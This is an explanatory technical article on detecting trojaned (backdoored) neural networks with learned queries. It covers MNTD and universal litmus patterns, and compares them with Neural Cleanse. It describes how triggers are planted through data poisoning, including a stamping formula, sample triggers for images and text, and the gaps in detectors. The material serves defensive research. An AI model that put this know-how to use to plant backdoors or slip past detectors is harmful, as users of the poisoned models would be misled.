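# Learned query inputs for black-box trojan detection: meta neural trojan detection and universal litmus patterns

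## Trojaned models and detection by a few queries

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour planted in a machine-learning model to appear only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one that has no trojan. Ordinary use therefore does not reveal the trojan, and a tester usually does not know what the trigger looks like.

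One family of detectors looks for trojans using a handful of artificial inputs, called queries. The tester feeds them to the suspect model, and a second, much smaller classifier reads the model's outputs and returns a score. A higher score means a trojan is more likely. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, optimizes the queries and the small classifier together. The two main examples, both from 2019, are universal litmus patterns (ULP), for image classifiers, and meta neural trojan detection (MNTD), which was also tested on speech, tabular data and text.

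The standard example of a trojan involves a traffic sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a sign recogniser on 8,612 US road images, with signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. To plant the trojan, they copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs, changed the label to "speed limit", and added these copies to the training set. The network learned to read signs, but also to label a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. It misread 90.3% of the stop signs that had the square. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

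Measuring accuracy on images the attacker never saw does not reveal a trojan, because those images contain no trigger and the trojan stays inactive. On clean signs the trojaned recogniser averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honestly trained one. Its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while its accuracy on warning signs rose, but a buyer without an honestly trained version of the model has nothing to compare the 82.9% with. When Gu and colleagues planted trojans in a recogniser of handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell. The attacker also controls the training and can keep adjusting it until the model meets whatever accuracy the buyer asks for.

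*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists three ways a trojan can enter a model: a third party may supply the training data, run the training, or provide the finished model. Retraining a finished model for a new task does not reliably remove the trojan. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a trojaned US traffic-sign recogniser on Swedish signs, and the new model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

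### What the tester has to work with

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MNTD, distinguishes three levels of trojan detection. Dataset-level detection searches the training data for poisoned examples. It requires access to that data and misses attacks that change a model's weights directly. Input-level detection runs while the model is in use and checks whether each incoming input would set off a trojan. Model-level detection, which includes ULP and MNTD, produces a single verdict on the whole model before anyone relies on it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a model marketplace operator who wants to vet the models on sale.

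Such a tester has black-box access, so they can submit inputs and read the output scores but cannot see the weights. They do not have the training data, and they do not know the target class or the trigger, which may be a small patch or a faint pattern blended over the whole image. An "all-to-all" trojan has no single target class, since the trigger moves every class to a different one (a 3 becomes a 4, a 4 becomes a 5).

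MNTD still requires the tester to have a small clean dataset for the same task. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the attacker held half of the original training set and the tester held a separate 2%. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) describes its method as needing neither the training data nor tests on clean data, which is true when a model is being tested. But the detector learns from other models that someone must first train, and in the paper's experiments those models were trained on the same benchmark datasets as the models under test.

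"Output scores" can mean logits or probabilities. A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total. If the logits for stop, speed limit and warning are 4, 1 and −1, the probabilities are 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. ULP uses logits, whereas black-box access as defined by Xu and colleagues provides only probabilities. The difference is small, because the probabilities determine the logits up to a constant added to all of them.

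Detection is much harder when the interface returns only the winning label. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses "black box" in this stricter sense, and it also crafts queries whose labels are likely to change if anyone alters the model. Any changed answer proves tampering because the tester built the original model and recorded its answers, but the buyer of an unknown model has no such record.

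ULP and MNTD replace the missing record with reference models, which Xu and colleagues call shadow models. The tester trains some of these models clean and trojans others on purpose, so the tester knows in advance which are trojaned. The classifier that learns from their outputs is called a meta-classifier because it classifies other models.

### The main alternative: a trigger for every class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the trigger itself. It assumes that in a trojaned model a small patch is enough to push any image into the attacker's class, while pushing every image into an ordinary class takes a much larger change. For each class *t*, the program searches for a mask *m* (which pixels to overwrite, and how strongly) and a pattern Δ (the colours to put there) that minimise ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x* stamped with *m* and Δ)) + λ|*m*| over a set of clean images *x*. The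 first term penalises outputs of the model *f* other than *t*, and the second penalises a large mask. The program then flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median size by more than twice the typical deviation from that median. The method is slow because each class needs a separate optimisation, with many passes forwards and backwards through the network. Wang and colleagues report 14.6 seconds per class, which comes to 5.2 hours for a face recogniser with 1,283 people in it, and up to 17 days for larger models. Dropping unpromising classes early cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3. The search also needs clean images and access to the model itself to compute gradients. It can also find triggers that nobody planted. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), it reconstructed a near-perfect trigger for a class that was never poisoned. Researchers still use the method as a standard test, and the version in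 *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) runs 300 iterations for every class.

Kolouri and colleagues report that their method takes about 20 milliseconds to check a traffic-sign model, against about 30 minutes for trigger reconstruction. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of learned queries, because the 30 minutes are for a variant they built themselves, which runs a search for every pair of source and target classes. The German traffic-sign benchmark they used has 43 classes, so the variant runs 1,806 searches where Neural Cleanse would run 43. If each search took the same time, Neural Cleanse would need under a minute, which is still about two thousand times as long as 20 milliseconds. Each of its searches would probably take longer, though, since it draws on images from all classes. The 20 milliseconds also exclude the time to train the reference models, which the tester must do beforehand.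 Learned queries therefore make most sense for someone who has many similar models to check.

### Where the learned queries came from

Researchers learned queries for other purposes before using them to detect trojans. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) studied how much a hidden model's outputs reveal about how it was built. They trained 10,000 small classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), which took 40 GPU-days. The classifiers differed in 12 attributes, including the number of layers, the training algorithm, the batch size and the share of the data used. After dropping the weaker classifiers and adding ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, they had 11,282 models. They used 5,000 to train a meta-classifier and another 1,000 as the hidden models.

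With 100 ordinary digit images as queries, the meta-classifier named the attributes correctly 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% by chance. Accuracy rose to 80.1% when gradient descent also changed the pixels of the 100 images. This step propagates the meta-classifier's error back through the digit classifier to the pixels, so it requires access to the digit classifier's internals. That access is needed only for the 5,000 training models, which the researchers owned. The hidden model only has to answer queries, and black-box trojan detection with learned queries depends on this difference in access.

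Oh and colleagues also tried using a single image without a meta-classifier. They adjusted the image until digit classifiers with max-pooling (a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch) classified it as "1" and those without max-pooling classified it as "0". On hidden models, the predicted digit correctly showed whether the model used max-pooling 94.8% of the time.

When the hidden model returned only its top label for each of the 100 ordinary images, the average fell to 39.5%, barely better than chance. Good digit classifiers nearly all agree on the top label, so it does little to identify which one is answering. When the model returned only the *least* likely digit, the average was 54.4%. Much of the identifying information is in the scores of the losing classes. This bears on trojan detection because a tester who sees only labels loses most of that information.

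Oh and colleagues also tested how well the queries work when the hidden model differs from the training models. They trained on networks with two or three layers of each main kind and tested on networks with four. The learned queries kept 80.7% of their margin over chance, and the ordinary images kept 77.1%. In the worst mismatch they tried, where the training algorithm and batch size both differed, the learned queries kept 70.0%. This is encouraging, but all these networks shared one basic design, so the test gives little evidence about a target of an entirely different type. The networks were also all trained on MNIST. The follow-up work *DREAM* (2023) treats this shared dataset as the method's main practical limit, since a tester can seldom get the data behind somebody else's model.

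Whether a model contains a trojan is another yes-or-no attribute, so the same approach extends easily to trojan detection. Kolouri and colleagues released ULP in June 2019, and Xu and colleagues released MNTD that October. Kolouri and colleagues say they were inspired by universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make a network misread many different images. Xu and colleagues instead credit Oh and colleagues for the technique, which they call query tuning and which changes the queries by gradient descent while the meta-classifier trains. They use it because trojaned and clean models behave alike on most inputs, so randomly chosen queries may not tell them apart. Ten tuned queries were enough for their main experiments, and Kolouri and colleagues used at most ten.

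### From scores to a verdict

The meta-classifier gives each model a score, which should be higher for trojaned models than for clean ones. The usual measure of how well it does this is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose that three clean models score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and three trojaned models score 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. There are nine ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one, and the trojaned model scores higher in all of them except the pair 0.40 and 0.60, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

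The AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) uses it even for Neural Cleanse, citing the somewhat arbitrary choice of threshold for that method. But a tester who has to accept or reject a model needs a threshold. In the example, where the AUC is 0.89, a threshold of 0.35 catches all three trojaned models but wrongly flags one clean model, while a threshold of 0.65 flags no clean models but misses one trojaned model.

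In practice the tester goes through these steps:

1. Prepare the reference models: train many models for the same task as the target, some clean and some with trojans of various kinds, and set part of them aside.
2. Train the queries and the meta-classifier together on the remaining reference models, so that the scores separate clean from trojaned.
3. Test the detector on the models set aside, preferably with triggers that it did not meet in training, and compute the AUC.
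4. Choose a threshold from the scores of models with known labels, according to how many false alarms are tolerable.
5. Submit the queries to the target model, join its outputs into one list of numbers (ten queries to a traffic-sign model with 43 classes give 430), pass the list to the meta-classifier, and compare the resulting score with the threshold.

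## Training the queries and the classifier together

Each training example for a detector with learned queries is a reference model, a complete neural network labelled clean or trojaned.

### Planting trojans in the reference models

Xu and colleagues train 2,048 clean reference models on the tester's small dataset, all with the same settings but different random starting weights. Trojaned reference models are harder to produce because the tester does not know which trojan to plant. Xu and colleagues therefore use what they call jumbo learning, in which each of another 2,048 reference models gets its own randomly drawn trojan. They hope that a broad enough mixture will teach the meta-classifier what trojaned models have in common.

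Every trojan in the mixture comes from one formula for stamping a trigger onto an input *x*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·((1 − α)·*t* + α·*x*)

The multiplications run pixel by pixel. The mask *m* sets the trigger's place and shape, with 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. Where the mask is 0, the second term vanishes and the pixel keeps its old value. Where the mask is 1, the pixel becomes a mixture of the original and the pattern *t*, which holds the trigger's colours. The transparency α is the original pixel's share of that mixture. For example, suppose a white trigger is placed over a dark pixel with value 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white. At α = 0 the trigger covers the pixel completely and the new value is 1. At α = 0.9 the new value is 0.28, a change that is hard to notice. The image is given the target label *y*ₜ regardless of what it showed.

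This formula covers quite different attacks. The yellow square on the stop sign uses a small mask with α = 0, and a faint pattern blended over the whole picture uses a mask of all ones with α close to 1. For sound, the mask marks a stretch of time and the pattern is the added signal. For household electricity records, one of Xu and colleagues' test trojans sets consumption between 9 and 10 on weekday mornings to zero. Its mask selects those hours, and both the pattern and α are zero.

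On their poster, Xu and colleagues list four things that vary between trojans: the mask, the pattern, the transparency and the target behaviour. The algorithm in the paper also samples a fifth, the poisoning ratio *p*. From a dataset of *n* examples, the program picks *n*·*p* at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, gives the copies the target label and adds them to the original data. For example, a tester with 2% of the MNIST training images has 1,200. If *p* is 10%, the reference model trains on 1,320 images, of which 120 carry the trigger and, with few exceptions, a wrong label.

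The sampled trojans cover only part of what the formula allows. In the image tasks, most triggers are solid patches of at most 5 by 5 pixels, and others blend random pixels over the whole picture. Each trojan sends every class to a single target class, so the mixture contains no all-to-all trojans. Every trojaned reference model gets its trojan from poisoned data, although some attackers alter the weights of a finished model directly. Xu and colleagues defend using only poisoned data by arguing that all the attacks activate the trojan by adding a pattern to the input. Two models that misbehave identically on the same trigger can then be treated as roughly equivalent, regardless of how the trojan was inserted.

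That argument has a gap. The tester does not know the trigger, so the queries are unlikely to contain it, and the detector has to rely on how a model behaves on other inputs. Two models with the same trigger could behave differently on those inputs, depending on how the attacker planted it. In practice this seems to have mattered little. When the attacker had modified an already trained network, the jumbo detector reached an AUC above 0.99 on MNIST models and 0.99 on CIFAR-10 classifiers, which sort small colour photographs into ten classes.

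The reference models can be less accurate than the models under test. In experiments where the tester held 10% of the training data, clean reference models for CIFAR-10 classified 51.5% of images correctly, against 61.3% for the clean target models. Across the jumbo reference models, the trigger worked 97.6% of the time for MNIST but only 80.9% for CIFAR-10. Some CIFAR-10 models labeled "trojaned" therefore probably contain a trojan that often fails, which adds noise to the labels.

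Kolouri and colleagues build a more uniform collection of models. They draw 20 triggers of 5 by 5 pixels in advance and use some in the models that train the detector and the rest in the models that test it, split ten and ten in the released code. Each trojan affects only one source class, so a trigger might make the model classify a 3 as a 7 but not affect other digits. MNIST has 90 source-target pairs, and they train ten models for each, which gives 900 trojaned models to match with 900 clean ones. They put the trigger in a random corner of the digit image or, for traffic signs, at a random spot on the sign. The ratio of poisoned to clean images is 50% by default, and they make sure that every trojan works more than 90% of the time.

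The two collections differ most in the variety of triggers. A jumbo collection has a new pattern for nearly every trojaned model, while half of the 900 MNIST models share just ten patterns, an average of 45 models per pattern. A detector trained on so few triggers could learn to recognise only those ten, so Kolouri and colleagues test it only on triggers that were not used in training. Their trojans are probably harder to notice in one respect, because a trojaned model still classifies nine of the ten digits normally when the trigger is present.

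### Two objectives

The papers use different letters for the same things, so this section uses one notation for both. There are *N* reference models *f*₁ to *f*_N, with labels *b*₁ to *b*_N that are 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. The *k* queries *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are each the size of an ordinary input. Every model distinguishes *c* classes, so its output for one query is a list of *c* numbers.

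MNTD joins a model's answers end to end:

*r*ᵢ = [*f*ᵢ(*z*₁), *f*ᵢ(*z*₂), …, *f*ᵢ(*z*ₖ)]

This list of *c*·*k* numbers is all that the meta-classifier learns about model *i*. The meta-classifier is a neural network with two layers and weights θ, and it turns the list into a score, META(*r*ᵢ; θ). Training then looks for the weights and the queries that minimise

Σᵢ *L*(META(*r*ᵢ; θ), *b*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all reference models and *L* is the binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a yes-or-no prediction. With the score *s* expressed as a probability, a trojaned model costs −ln *s* and a clean one costs −ln(1 − *s*). A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the model is trojaned and 2.30 if it is clean, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. The queries do not appear in the formula by name, but every *r*ᵢ depends on them.

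ULP minimises a similar expression:

Σᵢ *L*(*h*(*g*(*f*ᵢ(*z*₁), …, *f*ᵢ(*z*ₖ))), *b*ᵢ) + λ·Σⱼ TV(*z*ⱼ)

Here *f*ᵢ(*z*ⱼ) is the logits, *g* is a pooling operation that combines the answers to the *k* queries, and *h* is the meta-classifier. Kolouri and colleagues use a single-layer softmax classifier for *h*. It computes one weighted sum of the numbers in the list for "clean" and another for "trojaned", then converts the two sums into probabilities.

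The second sum is a penalty on the queries. TV stands for total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1 has 3. The penalty therefore favours patterns with smooth areas and few edges over speckle. One reason to want it is that the queries could otherwise fit quirks of the particular reference models used in training. Ten queries for CIFAR-10 contain 30,720 adjustable values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours, ten times over), and they are trained on fewer than a thousand reference models. MNTD has no such penalty in its jumbo objective, but it uses 4,096 reference models.

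For the pooling operation *g*, Kolouri and colleagues chose to join the lists end to end, as MNTD does. They also tried two shorter summaries, which keep either the largest or the average logit for each class over all the queries. With ten queries to a traffic-sign model, these summaries reduce 430 numbers to 43. They performed no better than the full list and sometimes worse. One would expect this, because a summary doesn't record which query produced which logit. If one query raises the "stop" logit in trojaned models and another lowers it by the same amount, the average does not change.

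The joined list also determines which target models a detector can handle. In both MNTD and ULP, the list has *c*·*k* entries, so the target must have the same number of classes, in the same order, as the reference models. The list's length does not depend on the number of layers or neurons in the target, so both detectors can accept outputs from an unfamiliar architecture. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls MNTD inflexible because its meta-classifier takes a fixed-length input, but credits ULP with generalising to architectures of different depth and width, a contrast the formulas do not support. Accepting outputs from an unfamiliar architecture does not guarantee a meaningful score. Kolouri and colleagues try to address this by applying random dropout to the reference models during training to imitate a wider range of architectures.

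### How an error reaches a query

Query tuning trains the queries together with the meta-classifier's weights θ, starting each query as Gaussian noise. A simpler method keeps the queries fixed, so that each reference model yields one list of numbers, and trains an ordinary classifier on those lists. Xu and colleagues found that the simpler method works poorly with randomly chosen queries and that the result depends heavily on which queries are drawn.

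One round of training begins with a forward pass. The program feeds the *k* queries to a reference model, joins the answers, computes the score and compares it with the label. Then the program works backwards. It first computes how much the loss would change if each of the *c*·*k* numbers in the list changed slightly. The *c* numbers that came from query *j* form one block, and the program carries that block back through the reference model, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In symbols, for reference model *i*,

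∂*L*/∂*z*ⱼ = *J*ᵢ(*z*ⱼ)ᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*f*ᵢ(*z*ⱼ)

The last factor is the block for query *j*. The Jacobian *J*ᵢ(*z*ⱼ) is a matrix that shows how strongly each output of the model responds to each pixel. For CIFAR-10, it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The superscript T means that its rows and columns are swapped. The standard backward pass computes the product directly, so the program never needs to construct the matrix.

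The result is one number per pixel, which indicates whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The program adds up these numbers over the reference models and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss. In the same round it also updates the weights θ. It passes the error back through the reference models' weights without changing them. If it changed them too, training could lower the loss by altering the clean and trojaned models until they were trivial to tell apart, and the detector would then be useless on a target that had not been altered in this way.

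The queries and the meta-classifier depend on each other at every training step. If the meta-classifier gives an output no weight, no error passes back through it to the queries, so the queries can only improve the outputs that the meta-classifier already uses. The meta-classifier, in turn, can only weight differences that the current queries bring out. A randomised variant of MNTD keeps the meta-classifier's weights random and trains only the queries. Xu and colleagues compare query tuning to feature engineering, the older practice of choosing a classifier's inputs by hand.

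The Jacobian depends on the weights and activations of every layer, so training requires access to the internals of the reference models. As in the earlier work of Oh and colleagues, it does not require access to those of the target, because the queries and θ are fixed before the target is tested.

Kolouri and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that optimising the patterns needs access only to the input-output relationship of the reference models. This is correct in principle, since one can estimate a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring the change in output. For CIFAR-10, that would take 3,072 extra forward passes per query, per reference model and per step. Anyone with access to the weights would use a single backward pass instead.

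### A two-pixel example

The procedure is easier to follow with invented models small enough to calculate by hand. Each input has two pixels, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and each model returns a single number. The clean model returns *z*₁. The trojaned model returns *z*₁ + 3·*z*₂, so it also responds strongly to the second pixel. The meta-classifier applies the sigmoid function, σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ), to the model's output and has no weights of its own for now.

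For the starting query (0.5, 0.1), the clean model returns 0.5 and the trojaned model returns 0.8, a gap of 0.3. The scores are σ(0.5) = 0.62 and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the query hardly distinguishes the models. The loss is −ln(1 − 0.62) = 0.97 for the clean model and −ln 0.69 = 0.37 for the trojaned one. The unrounded losses sum to 1.35.

With a sigmoid and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output is the score minus the label. For the clean model that is 0.62 − 0 = 0.62, and for the trojaned model 0.69 − 1 = −0.31. Backpropagation then multiplies each error by the model's response to each pixel. The clean model responds to the pixels with strengths (1, 0), so its share of the gradient is (0.62, 0). The trojaned model responds with strengths (1, 3), so its share is (−0.31, −0.93). The total is (0.31, −0.93).

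Moving against the gradient with a step of size 1 gives the new query (0.19, 1.03). The clean model now returns 0.19 and the trojaned model 3.28. The gap has grown from 0.3 to 3.09, and the summed loss has fallen from 1.35 to 0.83.

Almost all of the improvement comes from the second pixel. The first pixel raises both outputs equally, so the two models' updates to it mostly cancel. Only the trojaned model responds to the second pixel, so nothing offsets its update there. The calculation used the weights of the two reference models, (1, 0) and (1, 3). A tester who could see only the outputs 0.5 and 0.8 would not know which pixel to change.

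The clean model's score after the step is σ(0.19) = 0.55, still on the "trojaned" side of 0.5. Training the meta-classifier along with the query corrects this. In the simplest case, the meta-classifier adds one constant, initially zero, to the model's output before applying the sigmoid. The same step that widens the gap between the two models' outputs then also changes the constant to −0.31, which moves the dividing line into that gap. The clean model's score becomes 0.47, the trojaned model's becomes 0.95, and the summed loss falls to 0.68 instead of 0.83.

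A meta-classifier with two layers can separate some models that a single-layer one cannot. Suppose a second trojaned model returns *z*₁ − 3·*z*₂. For the query (0.5, 1), the clean model returns 0.5 and the two trojaned models return 3.5 and −2.5, so the clean output is exactly halfway between the trojaned ones. A single-layer classifier multiplies the output by a weight and adds a constant. The clean model's score is therefore also halfway between the trojaned models' scores, and the two trojaned scores can never be on the same side of it. More queries do not help, because the clean output is halfway between the other two for every query. A two-layer network can first compute the output's distance from 0.5, which is 0 for the clean model and 3 for both trojaned ones.

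By this reasoning, MNTD's two-layer meta-classifier should be safer than ULP's single layer. But the example exaggerates the danger because its models are linear, unlike real networks. With ten patterns and the single-layer classifier, Kolouri and colleagues reached an AUC of 1.00, to two decimals, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For those models, a second layer could evidently have improved detection little once the logits were tuned.

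Each step is also less reliable in a real network. In the example, a step of size 1 is safe because the response to the second pixel is 3 everywhere, but in a real network the response changes with the query, so the gradient is accurate only close to the current query. Xu and colleagues therefore set the learning rate, which controls the step size, to 0.001. They use this rate for the models, the meta-classifier and the queries, and train all three with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step for each number separately.

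The gradient is summed over the whole collection, so a pixel change that separates many of the 2,048 trojaned models from the clean ones affects it much more than a change that exposes only one particular trojan. Tuning therefore favours queries that work against many trojans at once, which is probably why they can detect triggers that were absent from the reference models.

### How much the tuning contributes

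Both groups tested what happens without query tuning. Xu and colleagues ran the jumbo detector with queries left at their random starting values, and the AUC fell by as much as 30%. Kolouri and colleagues replaced their patterns with images of random pixels and kept everything else the same, including the pooling and the type of classifier. With ten images, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.59 for random pixels and 1.00 for tuned patterns. On German traffic signs it was 0.54 against 0.90, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, it was 0.54 against 0.92. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the random images did little better than guessing on these three datasets.

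MNIST was the exception, with 0.86 for random images. Digit classifiers seem simple enough that a trojan leaves traces in the outputs for almost any input, at least when many of the training images are poisoned. Kolouri and colleagues checked this by reducing the ratio of poisoned to clean images from 50% to 25%, 12%, 5% and 1%, using five inputs each time. At 1%, detection with random images dropped to almost 60%, while the tuned patterns stayed above 95% even at low ratios. Tuning apparently matters most when the trojan leaves only faint traces.

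Training the queries and the meta-classifier takes far less time than training the reference models. In the MNIST experiments of Xu and colleagues, each of the 4,096 reference models took about 12 seconds to train on a single graphics card, or around 14 hours in total, while training the meta-classifier took 125 seconds. Checking a target model afterwards took 2.6 milliseconds. These reference models are tiny, with two convolutional layers, and the preparation time rises in proportion to the time each one takes to train.

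Kolouri and colleagues published trained models along with their code, so anyone repeating the experiments can avoid training some of the models themselves. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet collections can be downloaded from the project page, which lists the MNIST and traffic-sign collections as still to come. The instructions for the CIFAR-10 code specify 500 clean and 500 trojaned models for training the patterns, and another 100 of each for testing them. For Tiny-ImageNet, they specify 1,000 of each for training and another 100 of each for testing.

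### Training on clean models only

Jumbo learning requires guessing what attackers will do. MNTD's second variant, one-class learning, avoids this by using no trojaned reference models. Its meta-classifier learns what clean models look like and flags any model that looks different. Xu and colleagues adapt the idea from the one-class support vector machine, an older method for spotting unusual data points.

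Write *s*ᵢ for the score META(*r*ᵢ; θ) of clean reference model *i*. In this variant a high score means that the model looks clean, the reverse of the usual direction. Training looks for the weights θ, the queries and a threshold ρ that minimise

½·‖θ‖ + (1/ν)·(1/*N*)·Σᵢ max(0, ρ − *s*ᵢ) − ρ

The middle term penalises every clean model whose score falls below the threshold, in proportion to the shortfall. The last term rewards a high threshold, because a low one would accept every model. The first term, in which ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights, stops the meta-classifier from inflating all its scores. The tester chooses ν, between 0 and 1, to set how many false alarms are acceptable.

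With the scores held fixed, ν sets the fraction of clean models that fall below the best threshold ρ. A small increase in ρ improves the objective by the same amount through the last term, but worsens it by that amount times 1/ν times the fraction of clean models below ρ. The two effects balance when that fraction equals ν, so with 2,048 clean models and ν = 0.05, the best threshold leaves about 102 of them below it. Because this rule gives ρ directly, the program can alternate between a gradient step for the weights and queries and an exact update of the threshold. The 5% applies to the reference models, though, and new clean models may cause more false alarms.

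The method's weakness is that its objective does not reward queries for exposing trojans, because no trojaned model contributes to the sum. In the two-pixel example, the clean model's output does not depend on the second pixel, so training on the clean model alone would leave that pixel at 0.1 and the gap at 0.3. Queries that produce similar outputs from all models, including trojaned ones, would score very well on the one-class objective. Xu and colleagues give a related explanation for the variant's failures: a trojaned model behaves like a clean one on most inputs, so its list of outputs can look clean too.

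The one-class detector's results varied greatly by task. Against all-to-all trojans, it reached an AUC of 0.97 on MNIST and above 0.99 on the electricity records, but only 0.70 on CIFAR-10, where the jumbo detector reached 0.99. Against attackers who modified an already trained network, it did no better than guessing on either image dataset. The jumbo collection contains neither all-to-all trojans nor modified networks, but training on its imperfect examples was evidently much more useful than training on no trojans at all.

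### Text

Gradient descent changes a query by small amounts, which suits pixels. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255, but these levels are so close together that rounding a tuned pixel to the nearest one normally has little effect. Words can't be adjusted this way, because there is no word a thousandth of the way from "good" to "bad" for a small gradient step to reach.

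The same difficulty restricts the attacker, who cannot blend a faint trigger into the whole input because words are discrete. In the movie-review task of Xu and colleagues, where models judge whether a sentence is favourable, a trigger can consist of added words. One of their test trojans puts "yes" at the start of the sentence and "oh" at the end.

The first layer of these language models, called the embedding, replaces each word with a vector, here a list of 300 numbers, and the rest of the network works with those vectors. Gradient descent can adjust the numbers freely, so Xu and colleagues have MNTD tune a sequence of embedding vectors as a query instead of pixels. Most of the tuned vectors probably match no actual word. To test a target model, the tester inserts them directly after its embedding layer.

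An ordinary text interface accepts only words, so this requires access to the target's embedding layer, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. MNTD is therefore not a black-box method in the text task. The requirement was easy to meet in their experiments because the models used a fixed, pretrained embedding. If an attacker trained a new embedding, the problem would be worse than a lack of access, because the same 300 numbers could represent something quite different in the target than in the reference models. The tuned queries might then lose their effect even if the tester could insert them.

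## Testing the detector on a known architecture

A detector can score perfectly on its reference models by memorising them, so it has to be tested on models it was not trained on. How much such a test shows about generalisation depends on how far the test models differ from the reference models. In all the tests below, the reference models have the same architecture as the target.

### What the test keeps apart

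The triggers used to test the detector have to differ from those used to train it. Kolouri and colleagues keep the two sets separate on all four of their datasets, so they can claim to detect patterns that are new to the detector. The new patterns still resemble the old ones, because all twenty triggers for a dataset are the same size.

Xu and colleagues exclude from the reference models any trojan settings that occur in the attacker's models. This rule has little effect for images, because each trigger pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1 and an exact repeat is next to impossible. The attacker's trojans come from nearly the same mixture of small patches and blended patterns as those in the reference models, though the attacker's patches are opaque and three quarters of the reference models' patches are partly transparent. The main MNTD result therefore measures how well the detector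 recognizes new examples of a familiar kind of trojan.

Source and target classes can also leak information. If every reference model trained to classify a 3 as a 7 gives an unusually high logit for 7 on one of the queries, the meta-classifier could learn that shift, and a similar one for each of the other 89 pairs of digits, without learning anything about trojans in general. On traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, Kolouri and colleagues rule this out by using different class pairs in the test models. The reference and test models can still share a target class with different source classes, so they cannot claim to detect trojans with a new target class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they use new triggers in the test models but not new class pairs. Their AUCs are higher on these two datasets, but the other two also have many more classes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shared pairs helped.

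The third separation is between the tester's training data and the attacker's. Kolouri and colleagues use the same benchmark data for both sets of models, whereas in MNTD's experiments the tester has 2% of the data and the attacker has 50%, with no overlap. As a result, the tester's models are much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the clean reference models classify 39.3% of images correctly, compared with 61.3% for the attacker's clean models. A good AUC under these conditions supports the stronger claim that a detector can be trained on models much less accurate than the ones it will inspect.

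Xu and colleagues also trained the reference models on a different dataset. For MNIST they used USPS, an older collection of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 they used ten matching classes from Tiny-ImageNet, such as rockets for aeroplanes and camels for horses. Models trained on these substitutes classified 81.6% of MNIST images and 34.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The AUC stayed at 0.99 or above on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.83 for patches and 0.94 for blended triggers, compared with 0.92 and 0.95 when the tester had real CIFAR-10 images.

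### Results on familiar kinds of trojan

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on 256 trojaned and 256 clean models for each task and trigger type. The table gives the AUC of both MNTD variants and of Xu and colleagues' reimplementation of Neural Cleanse. A dash means Neural Cleanse does not apply.

| Task | Trigger | MNTD, jumbo | MNTD, one-class | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | patch | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
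| MNIST digits | blended | 1.00 | 0.50 or less | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | patch | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | blended | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Speech commands | short segment | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Speech commands | blended | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Electricity records | a few hours | 0.98 | 0.94 | – |
| Electricity records | blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Film reviews | one or two words | 0.89 | 0.50 or less | – |

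The jumbo detector's AUC ranges from 0.8923 on film reviews to 0.9999 on MNIST with blended triggers, and the mean of the nine values is 0.971. With 256 trojaned and 256 clean models, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.013, so a difference of 0.02 between two such results could easily be due to chance. The one-class detector stayed below 0.75 in five of the nine tests, and in two of those it did no better than guessing.

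The last column has dashes for electricity records and film reviews because Neural Cleanse cannot flag a model that has only two classes. The method looks for a class whose mask is far smaller than the median, but with two masks the median lies exactly halfway between them, so both are equally far from it. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) calculate that the anomaly score is then 0.67 for every model, while the method flags a model only above 2.

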